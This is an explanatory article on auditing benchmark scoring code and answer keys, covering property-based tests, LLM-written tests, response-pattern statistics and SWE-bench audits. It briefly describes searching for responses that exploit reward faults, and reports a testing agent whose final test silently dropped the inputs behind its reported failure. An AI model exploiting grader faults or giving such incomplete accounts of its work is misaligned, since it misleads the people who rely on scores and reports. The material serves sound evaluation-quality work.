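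A short training run on a disposable model is another form of directed search. The developer reads the highest-scoring responses and, for a sample of them, compares the reward with the result of a slower, more reliable check. The disposable model should be about as capable as the real one, because a weaker model may be unable to produce the response that triggers the fault.

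## Checks to run before a result is reported

Most of the tests described so far take minutes to run, and a benchmark's developers can run them as one routine before publishing a score. The quickest checks come first, because there is little point in running 10,000 random inputs through a grader that rejects its reference solution.

### A working order

1. Run the reference solutions and a do-nothing agent. SWE-bench builds a similar check into every task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of a task's tests must fail on the unrepaired code and pass after a correct repair, while others must pass both times.
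2. Write down the properties and the expected range of each output before looking at any results.
3. Generate inputs from a mixture of typical, extreme and boundary values, and run the scoring code on them.
4. Read the inputs behind the highest, lowest and most frequent outputs, since the properties cover only the faults that somebody thought of.
5. Reduce each failure to the smallest input that still causes it.
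6. Repair the code and keep the reduced input as a fixed test that runs after every later change.
7. Plant faults in the repaired code and count how many the tests catch. If the tests miss a fault that affects the output, either no property covers it or no input triggers it, so the tester goes back to step 2 or 3.
8. Score all saved model outputs again with the repaired code and publish the differences.

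The last step takes little compute if the harness stored the models' full answers, because nobody has to run the models again. The developers should count how many verdicts changed in each direction. If a repair turns 20 failures into passes and 18 passes into failures, the score on 200 tasks moves by only one percentage point, although 19% of the verdicts changed.

A repair should also apply equally to all models. *The Shared Word* (2026) describes a set of Dutch puzzles in which a model has to find one word that fits three clues. The researchers read a few models' answers that had been marked wrong and found that some did fit the clues. Adding only those words to the key would have favoured the models whose answers they had read. There were 18,866 different answers marked wrong, too many to check by hand, so they also reviewed every one that occurred at least six times, then scored all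 the experiments again with the longer key. A model that gives a correct but unusual answer can still lose a point.

### A random test for an answer matcher

Property-based testing tools do much of the work in steps 3, 5 and 6. QuickCheck, for the programming language Haskell, and Hypothesis, for Python, are two examples. The tester supplies the properties and a generator, which draws valid inputs. This sketch uses Hypothesis to test a function called `grade`, which returns true if an answer matches the key:

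```
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

numbers = st.integers(-1_000_000, 1_000_000)
styles = st.sampled_from(["{}", "{}.00", " {}", "{:,}"])

@given(numbers, styles)
@example(0, "{}.00")
def test_rewritten_key_passes(n, style):
    assert grade(style.format(n), str(n))

@given(numbers, st.integers(1, 9))
def test_extra_digit_fails(n, digit):
    assert not grade(f"{n}{digit}", str(n))
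```

The first test writes the correct whole number plainly, with decimal zeros, with a leading space or with commas, and the grader must accept every version. The second test adds a digit to the end of the number, and the grader must reject the result. This catches graders that accept everything or accept any answer containing the correct number.

Suppose the grader compares text, and the first failure is "-48213.00" against the key "-48213". Hypothesis then tries simpler inputs and keeps those that still fail, until it reports "0.00" against "0". The tester can tell from this that the size and sign of the number don't matter. If the fault is instead a parser that stops at commas, the reduction ends at "1,000", the smallest positive number written with a comma. The line that begins with `@example` carries out step 6 in the list by making Hypothesis try the reduced input on every run. After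 the repair, the tester should rerun the original input too, because a reduced input sometimes fails for a different reason.

The random draws depend on a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. Recording the seed lets a tester repeat a run exactly, but using the same seed for every run tests the same inputs each time. A seed also can't replace a saved input, because once somebody adds a fifth number style to the generator, the old seed produces different numbers and styles.

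Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If all 100 pass, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% by the 3/n rule, so it is worth raising the number to 10,000 or more for fast code such as an answer matcher.

Generators can also produce invalid inputs, which cause false alarms, but skipping these inputs can hide a fault. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) show a test of the database PostgreSQL that discards every query the server rejects, so the test can't detect a server that rejects valid queries. A test that skips every answer the parser can't read would likewise miss many of the parser's faults.

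### Tests written by language models

Writing properties and generators takes more thought than running them, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Naziri and colleagues compared two such systems in October 2026. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation for one feature of a program and prompts it for a list of properties, then for tests of those properties. It does not run the tests. Agentic-PBT is a coding agent that also reads the program's code, runs its own tests and revises those whose failures it classifies as false alarms.

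Both systems wrote tests for the same 30 features in each of ten programs, including databases, compilers and machine-learning libraries. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 5 as the model.

| | Agentic-PBT | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Cost of the model | $671 | $646 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real faults in a sample of 30 failures | 9 | 4 |

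A test counts as valid here if the testing software can run it. Naziri and colleagues don't count invalid tests, so the share of valid tests is unknown. In an earlier evaluation of Proptest-AI on Python libraries, 41.74% of the tests GPT-4 wrote ran without error and passed, but GPT-4 is a much older model.

Most failures were false alarms with both systems. The samples are too small to say which system is better, since the 95% intervals for the share of real faults run from 17% to 48% and from 5% to 30%. Naziri and colleagues counted a failure as a false alarm if the test expected something wrong or something the documentation doesn't specify. Benchmarks with short or vague scoring rules could easily produce more failures of the second kind, though these would show the developers which rules to clarify.

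In a separate search for bugs, Agentic-PBT tested 742 features, mostly in older versions of the same programs. After sorting the failures, the researchers reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 were duplicates of other people's reports, which leaves 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which are also the kind of error that matters most in scoring code. For example, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when its input was empty. The generated test found this by comparing the function's output with that of Python's own replacement function.

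None of the ten programs was a benchmark grader, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many faults the method would find in one. But one of the difficulties would probably arise with graders too. For one PyTorch function, the agent reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. Developers should therefore read the agent's reports as well as its tests, and ask it to list the inputs it excluded.

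The other difficulty was that programs often don't show what they have done. Cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, doesn't show whether it has read a line in its file as a setting or as a job. The agent got around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum, before the line, so that cronie would raise an error if it read the line as another setting. The problem is easier to solve in scoring code, because the harness can record the answer that the parser extracted. A test can then check that answer directly instead of inferring it from the verdict.

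### Sorting the alarms

At the rates in the sample, a person has to read about three of Agentic-PBT's failures, or seven or eight of Proptest-AI's, to find one real fault. If each takes ten minutes, reading all 627 of Agentic-PBT's failures would take about 105 hours, and all 1,298 of Proptest-AI's more than 216. Paying someone for those hours can easily cost more than running the model did.

Grouping the failures helps because one fault can cause thousands of them. Naziri and colleagues merged failures of the same test with the same error type and message, ignoring details such as particular numbers. In the search for bugs, a language model then discarded the failures it classified as false alarms and combined the rest into distinct candidates, and people read each candidate before reporting it. This screening probably explains why maintainers rejected so few reports. But nobody reviewed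 the discarded failures, so some may have been real bugs. A benchmark team could read a random sample of its discarded failures to estimate how many are real bugs.

Reporting alarms without first sorting real errors from false ones leaves that work to other people. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) criticises a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published papers and announced 872 major errors. An astrophysicist checked some of the claims and judged, for example, that the first was not an error at all. Durrett complains that people have ended up spending time fixing the AI's errors. The criticism is based on a few of the 872 claims, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but sending a benchmark's maintainers a long list of unchecked alarms will cause the same problem.

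### Wrong answer keys

All the tests above assume the answer key is correct. A person or a model has to solve the problem again to find a wrong key.

One quick way to find possible errors in an answer key is to look for questions where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review had found 34 of the 63 errors.

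The method is precise, but it missed 51 of the 85 errors that the expert review had corrected in the same set of questions, because the models didn't unanimously oppose the key. Even unanimous opposition doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since models may share a gap in their knowledge or misread a question in the same way, as *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns. The paper reports a manual check of three suspicious questions from GPQA Diamond, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

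Another approach is to have a model audit each answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions on which the four leading models disagreed or all 12 tested models failed, but the researchers mixed in 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor wasn't shown which group a question came from or what the models had answered, and it had to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined all 136 flags and upheld 125. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the order of the models. Many flags marked ambiguous questions rather than plainly wrong keys, and the researchers released them for clinicians to check.

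Even expert review can miss many errors when the problems are hard. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The collection may have changed between the two reviews, but the gap between 5% and 42% is large enough to suggest that the human reviewers missed many errors that the AI-assisted review helped to find.

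### Response patterns across models

Statistics can also show which questions to review first, without anyone solving them. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the assumption that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark measures about it. They show that, if answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance that a model of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly must then be

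1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Under the Rasch model, a stronger model is more likely to pass any given question, so passing one question should never make a model less likely to pass another. A wrong answer key can break this pattern, because strong models lose the point for giving the correct answer, while weak models sometimes choose the wrong answer that the key marks as correct. If one of five strong models passes a question and three of five weak models do, the correlation between strength and passing is −0.41, and someone should look at the question.

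Truong and colleagues used the results of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks to rank the questions by their average correlation with all the others. They gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each benchmark. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of those questions had real flaws.

The method found faults in scoring code as well as in answer keys. On GSM8K, the grader rejected "$7.00" where it accepted "$7", and "15.0" where the key was "15". It also took the last number in a response as the answer, even if the model was only repeating a condition from the question. A closer look at the first 100 GSM8K questions found flaws in about 30%, and 93.3% of the flaws were grading problems. The ten-line test above would have caught the decimal-zero errors before any model was tested. OpenAI's o1 model first reviewed these questions, and 98% of those it flagged were flawed,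 so it can save experts a lot of reading.

Response patterns don't reveal every flawed question. If every model fails a question, its results don't vary, so they can't correlate with results on other questions. With only the 12 models' results, the statistics would therefore have missed all 69 MMLU questions on which those models unanimously disagreed with the answer key. A good question can also look suspicious because it tests a different skill from the rest. An earlier audit had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as flawed, and none of the statistics found all 88. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is realistic for a popular benchmark but not for a new one.

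### Tests that reject correct programs

Coding benchmarks have hidden tests instead of answer keys, and these tests can depend on details that aren't in the task description. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a program read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original developers' fix but not in the description. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. The reference solution passes, so step 1 can't reveal the fault, and random inputs can't either.

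OpenAI found such tests by having people read them. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests were too strict about how to write the solution, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out, and in 5.1% there were other problems. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set of 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models struggled with. The roughly 82 tasks with serious problems make up 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks in this way.

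The audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. To investigate, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some tasks, which means they had seen those tasks in training. This problem is separate from scoring errors, because even a perfect grader would have given the models credit for remembered answers.

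OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. A program first examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

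The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that are too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the first program didn't flag.

### What to publish with the score

Readers can't tell from a score whether the grader ran on every attempt or which version of the grader was used. Liu proposes that leaderboards routinely publish a few extra facts, starting with the graded fraction, which is the share of attempts that reached the grader. If the entry for HAL's Generalist agent had read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have known, before comparing it with another agent, that nearly half its attempts were never graded. Such figures are rare. Liu cites a project that examined 50 software repositories for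 AI research and found that none reported how many runs had failed or been skipped.

Every score should also be reported with the versions of the grader and task data that produced it. When the developers re-score old outputs, they should publish the old and new results together, with the changes for each task. τ²-bench did this for its banking tasks, and it now keeps results from versions 1 and 2 on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them. Liu recommends that a re-scoring program stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run.

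Liu suggests printing the ratio of the total cost of all log entries to the total cost of top-level entries only. A ratio of exactly two is a sign that the harness has counted every call twice. Published logs should also label each action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

Corrections should be distributed with the data. HAL's maintainers put notes on their website, but anyone who had already downloaded the logs will not see them. Liu's solution is to include a machine-readable file in the dataset that lists the known errors, the records they affect and how to correct them.
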